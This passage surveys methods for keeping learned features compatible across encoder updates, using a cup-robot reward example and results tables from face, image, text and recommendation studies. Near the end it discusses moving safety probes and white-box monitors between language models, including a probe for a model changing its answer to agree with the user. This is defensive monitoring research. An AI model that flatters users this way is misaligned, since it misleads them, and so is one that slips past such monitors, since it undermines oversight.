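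In the main experiment, the new encoder was trained on 1.7 million photos of 59,000 celebrities, and the old one on the photos of half of those celebrities. The test set had about 130,000 photos and video frames of 3,531 people. Verification means deciding whether two sets of images show the same person, and search means finding a person in the gallery. The figures are percentages of correct matches at a fixed, low rate of false matches.

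| Encoder for queries | Encoder for gallery | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9 | 59.3 |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New, with a penalty on distance from the old features | Old | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| New, influence loss on the old celebrities | Old | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| New, influence loss on all celebrities, using averages | Old | 80.6 | 70.7 |
| New, influence loss on all celebrities, using averages | Same new encoder | 85.6 | 74.4 |
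| New, trained independently | Same new encoder | 87.0 | 76.9 |

The independent encoder was useless with the old gallery. With the influence loss applied to all celebrities, the new encoder achieved 65% of the search improvement and 30% of the verification improvement that full backfilling would have brought, without any change to the gallery.

The distance penalty is the feature penalty from the previous section, and its failure here is surprising. Shen and colleagues suspect that it constrains each vector too tightly. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, 2022) got the same result, which they attribute to the penalty pulling an image's old and new features together without pushing different people's features apart. The starting weights may also matter. In the experiments where the penalty helped, such as ANCHOR's, training began from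 the old weights, so the old and new features were identical at first.

The influence loss held the features in place well partly because the old classifier was so large. It had weight vectors for roughly 29,500 people, and the features had only 128 dimensions, so moving the features in almost any direction would have changed someone's score. The cup robot's developers could use the old reward head in the same way, by adding λ(w · φ_new(x) + b − height)² for labelled images. Like the narrow penalty, this would protect that head but not a stored goal. Protecting a stored goal would require many more heads, such as ones for the cup's position, its colour and the angle of the gripper.

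The influence loss only requires the old heads to give correct outputs for both the new vector of a goal picture and the stored one. Even with many heads, the two vectors can still differ, so the developers would have to check that no other scene scored higher than the goal itself.

The method failed in two of Shen and colleagues' tests. Adding a ReLU to the new encoder's output, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cut search accuracy on the old gallery to 17.7%, probably because the old features included negative values. Training the new encoder with a very different classification loss from the old one gave 45.5%, compared with 54.2% for the old encoder alone. The method also helped little when the old encoder was already good. With an old encoder trained on 90% of the celebrities, the new one improved search by only 0.05 percentage points and made verification slightly worse.

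### When the training data changes

A new encoder's training data may overlap little or not at all with the old encoder's. Zhang and colleagues tested five cases using 5.2 million photos of 93,431 people. They trained the old encoders on about 30% of the photos or 30% of the people. The table shows the percentage of searches whose first result was correct.

| New encoder's training data | Old queries, old gallery | New queries, old gallery | New queries, re-encoded gallery |
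|---|---|---|---|
| The old photos plus more of the same people | 69.9 | 72.9 | 80.8 |
| Different photos of the same people | 69.9 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| The old people plus others | 68.8 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| Other people only | 68.8 | 67.5 | 74.8 |
| The same photos, with a larger network | 69.9 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Their method doesn't use the old classifier. It builds a substitute from the average old features of every person in the new training data. Because the old encoder handles unfamiliar people less reliably, some of their photos get misleading vectors. The method therefore corrects each old vector before averaging, by mixing in the old vectors of photos that the new encoder considers similar. If V₀ contains the old vectors of one person's photos and E contains the similarities, scaled so that each row adds up to 1, the corrected vectors are

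V = (1 − λ)(I − λE)⁻¹V₀

with λ = 0.9. The correction helped only slightly, raising accuracy in the first case from 72.5% to 72.9%.

Zhang and colleagues say that search misses the compatibility criterion only in the fourth case, with no people in common. By their own figures, it also misses the criterion in the fifth, although verification improved in all five. The fourth case is more worrying for the cup robot, because an encoder trained only on kitchens might handle a goal from the laboratory worse than the old encoder did, even with training for compatibility.

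### Why one set of features may not serve both purposes

After full backfilling, Shen and colleagues' compatible encoder reached 74.4% in search, 2.5 points below the independent one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *BT²* that some loss of this kind can be unavoidable.

Suppose the gallery contains two photos of the same person, and their old vectors point at 0 and 60 degrees on a circle. The old vector of a third photo of that person, used as a query, points at 20 degrees. A better encoder might put the query at 30 degrees, equally close to both gallery vectors. But this would take it farther from the first one, which the strict criterion forbids. Moving it towards either gallery vector takes it farther from the other, so it has to stay at exactly 20 degrees. In higher dimensions the query could leave the circle, but that would take it farther from both. If the old query vector was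 slightly outside the plane of the two gallery vectors, the new one can move only slightly.

The argument proves that such conflicts exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on the strict criterion, whereas the accuracy test lets some pairs get worse if others improve. In practice, the loss in performance from requiring compatibility varies. On street-camera images of pedestrians, Shen and colleagues' compatible encoder scored 60.1 with a re-encoded gallery, almost the same as the independent encoder's 60.3.

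One complete solution is to run both encoders on every query and join their vectors. The system then compares the old half with old gallery items and the whole vector with new ones. This again keeps a frozen copy of the old encoder, so the system has to run two networks, and the vectors get longer with every update.

### Extra dimensions

BT² gets most of this benefit from one network and a few additional features. Take an old and a new encoder with 128 features each, and an allowance of 32 extra ones:

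1. The network outputs 256 numbers. Training makes the first 128 match the features of an independently trained new encoder, which the developers have to train beforehand.
2. A small layer computes 32 numbers from all 256, to capture what the old features contain and the new ones lack.
3. A learned rotation rearranges the 128 new features. The first 96 of the results are meant to hold what the two encoders have in common, and the other 32 what is incompatible.
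4. A second rotation mixes the 96 shared numbers with the 32 from step 2. Training makes these 128 numbers match the old features and work with the old classifier.
5. The final vector consists of these 128 numbers and the 32 incompatible ones, 160 in all. For comparison with old gallery items, the system uses only the first 128.

The rotations let the network sort its information without losing any. Zhou and colleagues keep each matrix a rotation throughout training by computing it as the matrix exponential e^A, where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

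They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. The old encoder had learned 500 of the 1,000 kinds of object. The new one had a different and more powerful design and learned all of them. The figures are percentages of searches whose first result was correct.

| Training of the new encoder | New queries, old gallery | New queries, re-encoded gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0 | 78.0 |
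| Influence loss | 41.1 | 74.8 |
| Influence loss, 32 extra features | 40.5 | 75.1 |
| BT², 8 extra features | 50.7 | 74.8 |
| BT², 32 extra features | 53.6 | 76.9 |
| BT², 128 extra features | 53.4 | 77.8 |

The old encoder alone scored 43.1%, so the influence loss missed the criterion on this measure, though it passed when a correct match anywhere in the first five results counted. Just adding 32 features did not help. BT² passed clearly with as few as eight extra features, and with 128 it almost matched the independent encoder on a re-encoded gallery.

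If a robot used this design, each stored goal would still be 128 numbers long. The reward would compare it with the first 128 features of the current image, while the policy could use all 160.

In *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2024) also add features, but they don't train an independent encoder first. Their network's features h consist of a compatible part and an extra part. They train the compatible part to work with a fixed classifier built from the old encoder's class averages, and to point in the same direction as the average for the correct class. All the features then pass through a learned rotation T before reaching the new classifier. After training, the developers discard T and the classifier and keep h.

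The rotation is meant to let the network learn new classes without disturbing the compatible part. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, and on ImageNet, the method kept new features compatible and was more accurate than several earlier ones. It is less clear why, because the earlier algebra implies that an ordinary linear classifier could absorb the rotation and produce the same output without the extra layer. Any benefit must therefore come from how the layers behave during training.

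### Fixing class positions in advance

The influence loss ties each encoder only to the one before it. Shen and colleagues trained three encoders in a row, on 25%, 50% and 100% of their data. In verification against the first gallery, the first encoder scored 41.5%, the second 56.3% and the third 54.0%. The third was still compatible with the first, but it had lost some of the second's improvement.

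Compatibility is harder to maintain over a longer sequence of updates. Zhou and colleagues trained four generations of image networks (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and a vision transformer), each to be compatible with the one before. With the influence loss, ResNet's queries scored 48.9% on the VGG gallery, below the 58.4% for VGG's own queries. With BT², they scored 61.5%, against 61.0% for VGG's, and every later encoder remained compatible with every earlier gallery. But each update added 32 features, so the vectors grew from 128 numbers to 224. Zhou and colleagues expect operators to backfill eventually to return to the original size.

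CoReS instead has all encoders share positions that the developers choose before training the first one. Biondi and colleagues show why fine-tuning alone doesn't keep positions stable. They trained a small network with two output features to recognise five handwritten digits. When they added a sixth digit and fine-tuned the network, the other five moved apart to make room, and the angles between them changed.

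In CoReS, the classifier's weight vectors never train. They are the corners of a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron. All corners of a simplex are equally far apart, so no class starts out closer to one neighbour than to another. A space of d features has room for d + 1 classes. The developers assign some corners to the current classes and reserve the rest. The loss for an image with features φ(x) and correct class y is

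−log( exp(w_y · φ(x)) / Σ_j exp(w_j · φ(x)) )

where the sum includes the reserved corners. Training therefore pushes the features of current classes away from the places that future classes will occupy. For each update, the developers train a new network on all the old and new data, without using the old network.

Biondi and colleagues counted how many pairs of encoders in a sequence met the criterion. Nine updates produce ten encoders and 45 pairs.

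| Test | Updates | Influence loss | CoReS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | 4 | 5 of 10 pairs | 9 of 10 |
| Small images | 9 | 5 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Faces | 9 | 4 of 45 | 26 of 45 |

Such counts can exaggerate small differences, because a pair passes or fails however narrow the margin. In the face tests, the two methods had almost the same average accuracy. Sharing fixed positions still clearly made compatibility last longer, but after nine updates nearly half the pairs were incompatible even with CoReS.

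The starting weights also affected the result. Over 20 runs of nine updates each, CoReS kept an average of 51% of pairs compatible when every network started from the same random weights, 45% when each started from its own random weights, and 38% when each continued from the one before. Continuing from the old weights worked worst of the three, although it seems the most natural way to stay close to the old encoder.

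The cup robot's developers could apply the same idea to a reward head. They would fix w = (1, 0) once and train every future encoder so that w · φ(x) equals the height of the cup in labelled images. Only the encoder would adapt, whereas ordinary joint training also adapts the head. Swapping height and redness would now change the loss, because the first feature would give the wrong heights. The developers would need height labels to train each new encoder, but they would not need the old encoder.

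Simplex positions require very long vectors when there are many classes. A collection of 81,313 landmarks required 81,312 features per image, so the vectors for its 760,000 gallery images would have filled more than 200 gigabytes. Biondi and colleagues kept only the 512 largest numbers in each vector. The new encoder was still compatible with the old one, while an encoder trained with the influence loss was not.

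### Class scores as features

Fixed positions have to be agreed on before the first encoder is trained, which rules out most existing models. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this requirement by using a classifier's outputs as the features.

An image classifier's last layer computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the third output stands for "dog" in two classifiers, training raises that output for pictures of dogs in both, even if the networks have nothing else in common. The labels determine what each output represents, so if two classifiers list their classes in the same order, neither can reorder its outputs without making errors.

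The method turns the probabilities into a vector for searching by subtracting 1/C from each, where C is the number of classes, and scaling the result to length 1. Confident predictions then point towards the corners of a simplex centred on zero. A second version scales the raw scores to length 1 instead, which preserves more of the differences between images of the same class.

Adding classes changes the simplex and rotates the existing corners by

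θ = arccos √( (C_old − 1)/C_old × C_new/(C_new − 1) )

Going from two classes to three turns the vectors for the existing classes by 30 degrees, and going from 50 to 100 turns them by about 6 degrees. To compare a new vector with an old one, the system drops the outputs for the new classes and centres the remaining ones again, which requires no training.

Ricci and colleagues prove that this makes the two strict inequalities hold on average if each class's vectors cluster around its corner according to a standard distribution on a sphere and the clusters become tighter with each update. The proof also requires corresponding corners to line up and different corners to be more than 90 degrees apart, which is why the method subtracts 1/C. The assumption that clusters tighten would fail for any class that the new encoder handled worse than the old one. In tests, the class scores remained comparable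 even between independently trained models from a public repository, and their advantage over other methods was clearest in long sequences of updates.

Class scores suit goals that the classes describe. A robot with the classes "cup on table", "cup in gripper" and "cup on shelf" could keep the goal "cup on shelf" across many encoders. But the labels don't require two classifiers to represent the height of a held cup in the same way, so a goal that depends on height would be less likely to keep its meaning when the encoder changes.

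### Updating one encoder at a time

Some search systems have separate encoders for queries and stored items. In text-to-image search, for example, one encoder processes the user's description and another processes the images. Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, published in November 2026, use this separation to update such a system in stages:

1. They train a new query encoder to find the right images among vectors from the old image encoder, which stays fixed. A learned linear layer helps the new queries fit the old space. The operator can start using this encoder at once, with the old gallery.
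2. They freeze the new query encoder and train a new image encoder to work with it. The operator then re-encodes the gallery gradually, while the same query vector searches old and new items together.
3. Once the whole gallery is new, they can remove the linear layer and train the query encoder a little further against the finished gallery.

All three stages use the ordinary training loss for search, which raises the similarity between a description and its image relative to the other images in the batch. The new encoder is compatible without a compatibility penalty because the vectors it has to match are fixed.

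Wang and colleagues tested three upgrades on two collections of captioned photos, COCO and Flickr30K. Two of the upgrades started from a Qwen encoder with 2 billion weights, and one from the older CLIP. The table shows the percentage of captions for which the right photo ranked first. The last column is for a new pair of encoders trained together without regard to the old gallery.

| Upgrade | Old system | New queries, old gallery | Gallery re-encoded | After stage 3 | Trained together |
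|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B to retrained Qwen 2B | 61.1 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.1 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.1 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

Accuracy rose by about 9 to 10 points before any gallery item had changed, and the finished systems scored at most one point below the pairs trained together. Training took 15 to 34% less computing time. Wang and colleagues adapted BT² to the same task, and their version did better on the old gallery in the CLIP upgrade (61.3%) but worse in the other two upgrades.

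In the first upgrade, the new encoder was retrained from the old one's weights. Even without compatibility training, its queries scored 67.5% on the old gallery, better than the old system. In the other two upgrades, which used a different network, queries from the new encoder on the old gallery scored less than 0.1% without compatibility training. Such training may therefore add little when an encoder has only been lightly fine-tuned, but a replacement needs it.

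Accuracy can be lower on a partly migrated gallery than on either the old gallery or the fully migrated one. In the CLIP upgrade, accuracy with BT² was 61.3% on the old gallery and 72.3% on the new one, but it fell to 13.8% when a tenth of the gallery had been migrated. Migrated items can get systematically higher similarity scores, which pushes correct old items down the ranking. In Shen and colleagues' face experiments, by contrast, accuracy rose steadily as more of the gallery was migrated, so the problem depends on the encoders.

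Wang and colleagues correct this by converting the scores of old and new items to a common scale, using two increasing functions fitted on separate data. The conversion doesn't change the order within each group, and it brought BT² back to 61.4%. Their own method needed it too. In the CLIP upgrade, that method's lowest accuracy was 36.6% without the conversion and 59.0% with it. A robot that chooses the nearest of several stored goals would have the same problem if only some of them had been re-encoded, but it usually has few enough goals to re-encode them all at once, if the pictures still exist.

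If the pictures are gone, the robot's developers can stop after the first stage. They would train a new encoder for camera images to match the vectors the old encoder computes for other pictures, and leave the stored goals unchanged. They would need a working copy of the old encoder only during training.

### What each method needs

Developers who want to update an encoder several times have to plan which parts of the old system to keep. The table uses Biondi and colleagues' counts for the influence loss and CoReS.

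| Method | Old encoder | Old classifier | Old training data | Over several updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence loss | Only for classes new to the old classifier | Yes | Yes, in its basic form | 4 or 5 of 45 pairs compatible after nine updates |
| Corrected class averages | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| BT² | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its tests | Compatible through three updates, with 32 more features each time |
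| Orthogonal layer | Yes | No, class averages replace it | Yes | Vectors grow with each expansion |
| CoReS | No | No, but all encoders share a fixed one | Yes | 23 to 26 of 45 pairs compatible after nine updates |
| Class scores | No | No, but the order of classes must match | Examples of the old classes | Vectors grow with the number of classes |
| RELAY | Yes, for images | No | No | Tested for single updates only |

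If the old encoder and classifier are both lost, a team can use only CoReS, which requires that the old encoder was trained with the fixed positions, or class scores, which must already be stored in the gallery. A team that expects to replace its encoder should therefore archive the encoder, its classifier or heads, and a sample of the training data when it stores its first goals.

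## Translating new features into the old space

Developers can train an encoder for compatibility only if they control its training. If the new encoder arrives finished from another company, they can still fit a map T that converts its features into estimates of the old ones. The old head then reads the converted features:

r(x) = w · Tφ_new(x) + b

A stored goal works the same way, with the reward −‖Tφ_new(x) − g‖.

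### Fitting a map from paired inputs

To fit T, the developers run the same inputs through both encoders. Nobody has to label these inputs, because the old features serve as the correct answers. The fit minimises

Σ ‖Tφ_new(xᵢ) − φ_old(xᵢ)‖²

Let the columns of a matrix Y be the old vectors and the columns of X the new ones. The least-squares solution is

T = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

This map can rotate, stretch and mix features freely, so it needs at least as many independent pairs as the new encoder has features. A stricter version, the orthogonal Procrustes problem, allows only rotations and reflections. Its solution starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection U, a set of stretches Σ, and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ. Leaving out the stretches gives the best map:

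YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, T = UVᵀ

Three scenes are enough to undo the cup robot's 30-degree rotation.

| Scene | Old features | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Cup high, grey room | (1, 0) | (0.87, −0.5) |
| Cup low, red room | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Cup high, red room | (1, 1) | (1.37, 0.37) |

Here M = YXᵀ has the rows (2.23, −0.13) and (1.87, 1.23). With two features, the angle of the best rotation has the tangent

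(M₂₁ − M₁₂) / (M₁₁ + M₂₂) = 2.00 / 3.46 = 0.577

which is the tangent of 30 degrees. T therefore has the rows (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), and it turns every new vector back to its old position. Least squares gives the same matrix, because these features match perfectly after the rotation. With real encoders they never do, and the two methods give different maps.

A linear map adds no computation when the robot runs. Since w · Tφ(x) = (Tᵀw) · φ(x), the developers can replace the head (1, 0) with Tᵀw = (0.87, −0.5) and discard T. The new head scores the three scenes 1, 0 and 1, as the old head did.

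### What no map can recover

A map can't undo a merger, for the same reason that a new head can't. If the new encoder outputs the sum of height and redness, the first two scenes in the table both have the features (1, 0), and any map, linear or not, sends them to the same point. The least-squares map fitted on these two scenes sends both to (0.5, 0.5), and the reward becomes half the height plus half the redness.

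A map can undo a split by adding the features for held and shelved cups together.

Changes that affect only some inputs are harder to translate. In the earlier daylight example, fine-tuning raised the encoder's output for a fully raised cup to 1.27 in daylight but left it at 1 in lamplight. A map fitted on daylight images multiplies the output by 0.79. This corrects the daylight reward but makes the lamplight reward too low.

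### Other teams' models on a changing encoder

The closest large-scale counterpart to a reward head on a changing encoder is in online shopping. To recommend purchases, one team trains an encoder for users and products. Other teams build models on its features, for example to detect fraud. The first team may not know who these teams are or what their models use, and each new encoder breaks all their models at once.

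Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, proposed training each new encoder together with a map back to the previous one. Let φ_k be version k of the encoder and W_k a matrix that converts its features into those of version k − 1. The loss is

loss on the recommendation task + λ × average of ‖W_k φ_k(x) − φ_{k−1}(x)‖²

The previous encoder stays frozen during this training, and the team can delete it afterwards. Unlike a penalty on feature movement, this loss allows the features to rotate as long as a matrix can undo the rotation.

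A model built on version j receives version k through a chain of matrices:

estimate of φ_j(x) = W_{j+1} W_{j+2} … W_k φ_k(x)

The team multiplies the matrices in advance, so a long chain costs no more to apply than a single map.

Every link leaves an error, δ_k = W_k φ_k(x) − φ_{k−1}(x), and the later matrices in the chain can enlarge it. Going from version 2 back to version 0, the total error is

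δ₁ + W₁δ₂

Suppose version 1 recorded the cup's height on a scale ten times smaller than version 0. W₁ then multiplies by ten, and an error of 0.01 made in the second update becomes 0.1 for a head built on version 0. Hu and colleagues therefore penalise each new error at the size it will have after conversion to every earlier version:

(1/k) × (‖δ_k‖² + ‖W_{k−1}δ_k‖² + … + ‖W₁ … W_{k−1}δ_k‖²)

This keeps each error from growing, but the errors still add up. If they are independent and equally large, the total error grows with the square root of the number of updates, so four updates produce twice the error of one.

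Hu and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and groceries. They trained five successive encoders on growing shares of the data, with larger networks over time. Five other models read the first encoder's features and never trained again. They predicted:

- whether a user would soon review anything
- whether a user would soon give a good rating
- whether a product's average rating was high
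- whether its ratings varied widely
- whether a particular user would like a particular product

The table shows the percentage loss in performance compared with running every old encoder forever. Each range covers the three datasets.

| Method | Loss on recommendations | Loss on the five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first encoder | 25.6–27.8 | 0 |
| Keep fine-tuning the first encoder | 7.7–24.7 | 5.5–7.5 |
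| New encoders, no map | 0 | 22.1–30.8 |
| New encoders, linear map fitted afterwards | 0 | 6.4–10.3 |
| New features trained to equal the old ones | 9.0–11.3 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Map trained jointly, each error penalised once | 2.9–4.0 | 1.0–2.2 |
| Map trained jointly, errors penalised after conversion | 3.0–3.4 | 0.1–0.7 |

The failures are worse than the percentages make them look. Even with every encoder kept, the five models had an average AUC of only 0.66 to 0.73, and guessing gives 0.5. A loss of 6 to 10% therefore removes a quarter or more of the models' advantage over guessing. With the method in the last row, they lose less than 3% of that advantage.

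Joint training helps because it can lead the encoder to learn features that a matrix converts well, whereas fitting a map afterwards doesn't influence the encoder. Joint training also lowers performance on recommendations by about 3%, and λ controls the trade-off between the two columns.

### Maps fitted after training

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, argues for paying no such price. Tying a new encoder to an old one makes its developers compromise for the convenience of whoever runs the search system. Vejendla leaves both encoders alone and fits a map that converts new queries for use with an old gallery, using 20,000 items that both encoders have processed. There are three kinds of map:

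- a rotation, from the Procrustes formula
- a low-rank affine map, T(z) = UVᵀz + t, in which U and V have only 64 columns each and t is an offset
- a small neural network that adds a correction to its input, T(z) = z + W₂σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, with 256 hidden units and σ a smooth relative of ReLU

The last two also rescale each output feature. Vejendla tested them on three text collections and one image collection, each with a million items. In the table, 100% means that the first ten results contain as many of the right items as they would after re-encoding the entire gallery.

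| Map | News | Encyclopedia | Emotion texts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 58.9 | 72.3 | 63.5 |
| Rotation | 97.4 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Low-rank affine | 98.3 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| Small network | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Every map took less than 10 microseconds per query. With 5,000 pairs instead of 20,000, the small network still reached 97% on the news texts. Its remaining failures mostly involved rare names and articles on the border between two topics.

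The results depend on the two encoders being similar. When the old encoder was GloVe, a much simpler method that averages word vectors, the small network reached 71.5% and the rotation 58.7%. A single map also did badly when different parts of the gallery had drifted differently, as with the cup robot's two kinds of light. In an artificial test, one map scored 85%, while separate maps for the two halves averaged 94%.

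Vejendla estimates that training a map instead of re-encoding the texts reduces computation more than a hundredfold. This assumes that re-encoding and indexing a million texts takes about 100 GPU-hours, but elsewhere in the paper Vejendla estimates 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour for re-encoding the same number. On the lower estimate, training a map for a minute or two would still take tens of times less computation.

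### Postponing re-encoding

In *When the Bill Falls* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. The first is that an operator who wants to retire the old gallery must eventually run every document through the new encoder, whatever serves the queries in the meantime. A map therefore delays this work without reducing it. Vejendla accepts this and presents the map as a temporary measure.

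The second objection is more serious. Vejendla compares the map with the new encoder, but the operator could keep using the old one, so a map should have to beat the old encoder, as in Shen and colleagues' test of compatibility. In one typical upgrade, the old encoder put 83.4% of the relevant passages in its first ten results and the new one put 88.1%, so a map would have to keep more than 94.7% of the new encoder's performance to beat the old one.

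Zhao and colleagues fitted five kinds of map to 15 pairs of encoders. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the new encoder's performance.

| Upgrade | Old encoder | Best map |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to BGE base | 94.7 | 64 |
| BGE small to BGE base | 98.3 | 78 |
| BGE base to Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 86 |
| CodeSage small to CodeSage base | 99.9 | 99 |
| Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 8B | 95.4 | 96 |

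Only the last pair had a map that beat the old encoder, and it captured 11% of the possible improvement. In the CodeSage row, the best map reached 99%, as good as anything Vejendla reports, but it still performed worse than the old encoder.

The two studies measured success differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted a result as correct if the new encoder would have chosen it. Zhao and colleagues used search queries and passages judged relevant to those queries. The two studies also tested different encoders, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

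Their preferred alternative re-encodes documents as queries need them. A search of the old gallery returns 50 candidates, and the new encoder processes those it hasn't already encoded and ranks all 50. In the MiniLM upgrade, this came within 0.23 percentage points of the new encoder's recall after re-encoding 26% of the documents. The wait is much longer than with a map, since encoding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds.

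The accounting argument hardly applies to a reward head, which has no gallery behind it and can use a folded map indefinitely, but the argument about the right comparison does. The cup robot's developers want the reward to keep its meaning, and the old encoder with the old head already achieves that, so they should compare the translated head with that pair. If the translated head does worse on the anchor images, they should keep a frozen copy of the old encoder for the reward and use the new encoder only for the policy. If the map is good, they don't need to run both encoders.

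### Moving probes between language models

Researchers have also fitted maps between different language models so that a probe trained on one can be reused on another. This is a harder test than mapping between a model and its updated version, because the two networks never shared any weights.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, penalising the pair if a round trip failed to return to its starting point. A round trip from the small model raised the error in predicting text by less than 1%. A round trip from the large model raised it by 1.4 to 13%, because the small model's features have fewer dimensions and can't hold everything the large model's features do.

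Chen and colleagues trained probes on a model with 70 million weights, then applied them to the converted features of a model with 160 million. Their average accuracy over eight classification tasks was about the same as that of probes trained on the larger model itself.

However, features can transfer well on average while some fail completely. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are added to a model's features to change its behaviour, in this case to make it answer in a particular language. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. In a separate analysis, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well, but those that respond to subject matter, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or very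 badly. A reward usually depends on subject matter, so its developers need to test whether the particular feature it uses has transferred well.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* shows that the map that most accurately reproduces the old features on held-out inputs can be the wrong choice. Its experiments covered six models from four families, giving 30 source-target pairs, and fitted each map on 600 ordinary, unlabelled sentences. Of six kinds of map, a Procrustes rotation reproduced the features least accurately but gave the best probes, with an average AUC of 0.88 over four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the others. Using 20,000 sentences didn't change the order.

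The cup robot shows how this can happen. Suppose its encoder hasn't changed at all, and the objective is height minus half the redness. In the images used for fitting, redness has a variance of 1, but the cup rarely leaves the table, so height has a variance of only 0.01. Ridge regression, a common form of least squares that penalises large entries in T, shrinks a feature of variance v by the factor

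v / (v + λ)

With λ = 0.01, redness keeps 99% of its size and height keeps only 50%. The map reproduces the features well on average because height contributes little to the total, but the reward has become half the height minus half the redness. A rotation can't shrink one feature relative to another, so it avoids this error.

In the language models, the strongest quarter of the directions accounted for 97% of the variation in the 20,000 sentences. But about 40% of the squared length of the probe for difficult mathematics problems lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of the directions seven times as much as the strongest quarter.

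This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that maps with smaller errors also did less damage to the other teams' models. But their most accurate maps came from encoders trained to be convertible, and they fitted each map on the same kinds of users and products that the other models scored. The choice of sentences used for fitting also mattered for the language models. Replacing 600 encyclopedia sentences with 600 from a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the AUC for detecting malicious instructions in an unfamiliar dataset by about 0.1. Increasing the number of encyclopedia sentences to 5,000 helped less.

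The simplest probes, which set w to the concept direction (the difference between the average features of the two classes), transferred best. Probes tuned for accuracy on the original model relied more on weak directions that the other model didn't share. On a test for unsafe prompts, the simple probes had an AUC of 0.97 after transfer, and the tuned probes had 0.91.

On three of the four tasks, the simple probes kept at least 94% of the above-chance AUC achieved by the same kind of probe trained on the target model. On the fourth, telling true answers from false ones, they kept 86%. Passing a probe through a third model usually lowered performance only slightly, with medians of 96 to almost 100% of the direct result, but the worst chain kept only 47%. Vejendla didn't test chains of maps, and this spread is a reason to check each chain.

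Probes transferred less well when the label described the model's own behaviour, such as whether it changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for the tuned ones. Two models can react differently to the same prompt, so even a perfectly translated probe would still predict the behaviour of the model it was trained on. The cup's height doesn't depend on the encoder, but a probe for "the robot is about to drop the cup" could go out of date whenever the policy changes.

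Another method needs no map. It describes each input by its similarity to a fixed list of reference inputs a₁, a₂ and so on:

sᵢ(x) = cosine of the angle between φ(x) and φ(aᵢ)

Rotating or swapping the features doesn't change these similarities, so a head that uses them would keep working after either change, but this requires training a new head on the similarities. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained this way remained useful across independently trained models, but sometimes failed even when the target model's features still contained the property. In the 30-combination comparison, rotations scored 0.11 to 0.19 higher in AUC than this method.

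### Carrying a utility function into a new model of the world

All these maps need inputs that both encoders have processed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies an agent that has only two models of the world, an old one that defines its goals and a new one that it now believes. For example, an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic objects.

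In de Blanc's account, each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action a, a matrix Pᵃ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix S gives the probability of each observation in each state. The utility function U₀ assigns a value to every state of the old model.

The procedure looks for two translations. F turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and G does the reverse. If 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, the translations should satisfy

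G P₀ᵃ F ≈ P₁ᵃ and F P₁ᵃ G ≈ P₀ᵃ for every action a
S₀F ≈ S₁ and S₁G ≈ S₀

The first line means that the agent can predict the result of an action in one model by translating into the other, predicting there and translating back. The second means that translated states should lead to the same sensations. A search adjusts F and G to minimise the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence. The new utility of a state s is then its expected old utility:

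U₁(s) = Σ F(o, s) U₀(o), summed over the old states o

de Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation found in ten searches matched the two ends with each other and divided the middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end therefore got a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the new middle square would have received a utility of about one half, and it is less clear that anyone would want that.

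The procedure assumes that both models describe the same reality and therefore resemble each other. It also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, because these are the only things the two models share. States that lead to the same sensations and respond to actions in the same way are interchangeable. Suppose the old model contains two identical-looking cups, the owner's and a guest's, and the utility function values only the owner's. Exchanging the two cups in F and G would leave the mismatch unchanged, so the search could attach the value to the wrong cup.

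de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It also leaves open what to do when the sensors change, so it wouldn't cover a cup robot that got a new camera.

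## Storing examples and recomputing goals and states

Developers need to translate a goal between feature spaces only if they have it solely as a vector. If the cup robot's developers still have the goal picture, they can run it through the new encoder to get a current goal embedding, without a map from the old feature space to the new one.

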